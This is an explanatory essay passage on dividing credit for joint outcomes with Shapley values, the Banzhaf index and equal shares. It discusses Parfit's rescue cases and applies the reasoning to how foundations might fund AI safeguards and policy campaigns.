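AI safeguards may have tipping points too. If developers hesitate to accept outside audits while their rivals avoid them, the rest may accept them once enough companies are audited, but nobody knows how many that would take. Côté and Steuwer still think the exercise can be useful, since "even unreliable estimates may reliably favour some programmes over others". In the worked example, the researchers get at least half of the credit and the public at most 1/6, whatever the value of p.

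### Banzhaf and equal shares

The Banzhaf index, which the lawyer John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 to measure voting power, treats every group of actors as equally likely instead of every order. For each actor, we count the groups that would fail without that actor and succeed with it. There are three such groups for the researchers: the government alone, the public alone, and the two together. For the government and the public, there is one each, the group containing only the researchers. Dividing each actor's count by the total of five gives the shares below.

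| | But-for effect | Shapley | Banzhaf | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 | 1/3 |
| Government | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/3 |
| Public | 0 | 1/6 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

The Shapley and Banzhaf figures are close here, and uncertainty about p matters more than the choice between them. The Banzhaf index also depends on the list of actors. If we split the government as before, the public's share falls to 1/10 when either part is enough and rises to 3/10 when both are needed.

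Dividing credit equally requires no guesses about other groups, which is an advantage when the actors can't agree on the history. But it gives the only supplier of the technique no more credit than either source of pressure, and it rewards anyone who gets onto the list. A fourth organization that only issued a press release would receive 1/4 of the credit, whereas it would receive none under the Shapley and Banzhaf rules.

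Before we divide by the total, the Banzhaf count has a different use. The government was decisive for one of the four groups that the other two actors could form. So if each of the others had an independent 50% chance of acting, the government would have a 25% chance of making the difference. Aziz and colleagues note that this version is better for measuring the chance of influencing a decision but unsuitable for sharing anything out, because the figures don't add up to one. (In the example they add up to 1.25.)

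### Looking back and looking ahead

An actor deciding what to do next needs to know its chance of making a difference, not its share of the credit. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows how shares can lead to bad decisions. A hundred trapped miners can be lifted out if four people stand on a platform, and four people are ready to do it. A fifth person could join them or go elsewhere and save ten lives alone. If the fifth person joins, each rescuer's share is twenty lives, which looks better than ten. But the miners will survive either way, so joining means ten people die needlessly.

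In Parfit's second case, a hundred people can be saved only if all four available rescuers take part, but one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. Under the rule, that rescuer's share of the joint rescue is only twenty-five lives, so the rescuer should leave, and fifty fewer people are saved overall. Parfit concluded that people should choose the act that benefits people most. On that view, each of the four saves a hundred lives with the others' help, and he didn't think it mattered that these claims add up to four hundred.

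The shares in these two cases equal the Shapley values if we count only the joint rescue. A defender of the Shapley value can reply that the calculation should include what each person could do alone. In the second case, any incomplete group that includes the rescuer with the alternative can still save fifty people. That rescuer adds fifty lives in three-quarters of the orders in which the rescuers could join and a hundred in the rest, for a Shapley value of 62.5. Leaving gives a value of 50, so the rule now correctly recommends joining.

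This reply works, but it also shows that dividing the credit was unnecessary. When a choice changes only what the whole group achieves, each member's Shapley value changes by that difference divided by the number of members. Joining saves fifty more lives, and fifty divided by four is 12.5, the difference between 62.5 and 50. Shapley values therefore rank the options in the same order as total lives saved, and the total is easier to calculate.

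In Sempere's example, neither Alice nor Bob has decided yet, which makes it harder for Parfit's side. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post defending Parfit, considers a similar case in which four people can save a hundred lives together or fifty each alone. It argues that anyone who thinks carefully about what the others would do will get the right answer. If one person's refusal would lead the others to save fifty each, refusing saves two hundred lives in total, so the counterfactual rule recommends refusing. If the other three will wait at the joint rescue whatever happens, joining saves a hundred and refusing saves only fifty.

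That is right for each person separately, but it can lead the group to a worse result. If all four expect the others to join, each is correct to join, and together they save a hundred lives when they could have saved two hundred. Parfit himself warned against looking only at single acts. He held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference alone. The four can avoid the worse result by talking and comparing joint plans by their total results, which doesn't require dividing the credit.

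If funders can't talk to each other, the right choice depends largely on whether the others' choices are already settled. Once Bob has paid for his half of the joint project, Alice can add 15 units by paying for hers or 10 by funding something else, so she should complete the project. A simple application of the Shapley value would credit her with only 7.5 units, half of the 15, and wrongly favor the alternative. Treating Bob's payment as fixed corrects this. But funders deal with each other repeatedly, and if Alice always treats Bob's gifts as settled, she may learn to wait until he has paid and then claim credit for all 15 units.

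The blog post responded to the philosopher Leif Wenar's objection that a donor who claims to have saved a child from malaria leaves out the inventors of bed nets and the mother who decided to use one. A reader commented that Wenar was discussing how to share credit, while Parfit's rule is about how to decide what to do. This seems right. A donor can say that the child would have died without the gift, and the mother can say the same about her decision, without either claiming to have saved the child alone.

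A foundation that confuses credit for past work with the value of future funding could easily waste money on AI safeguards. In the worked example, the researchers earned 2/3 of the credit, but their technique now exists, so another grant to the same team might add nothing. Suppose the foundation is considering a campaign for government pressure on a second company, where the public alone has a 60% chance of securing the safeguard. If the campaign has an independent 50% chance of success, it raises the probability of the safeguard from 60% to 80%. That 20-percentage-point gain would be the same whether the government had earned 1/6 or 1/2 of the credit last time.

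Past results can mislead in a similar way. Côté and Steuwer criticize charity evaluators for assuming that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one, a habit they call "myopic marginalism". They imagine a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who judged the second by the first would never hire anyone. A campaign for an AI law can look useless until the law passes, and further spending on it may then achieve very little.

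Credit for past work can affect what people do next if they know the rule in advance. Suppose a foundation offers a prize for a safeguard that either of two groups could develop. If it pays only for but-for effects and both groups succeed, neither gets anything, so each has a reason to avoid a problem the other might solve. If it pays Shapley values, each gets half, which keeps a backup in place but may pay for unnecessary work. The foundation should choose between these rules based on how likely each group is to fail, since a backup is worth much more when the first attempt probably won't work.
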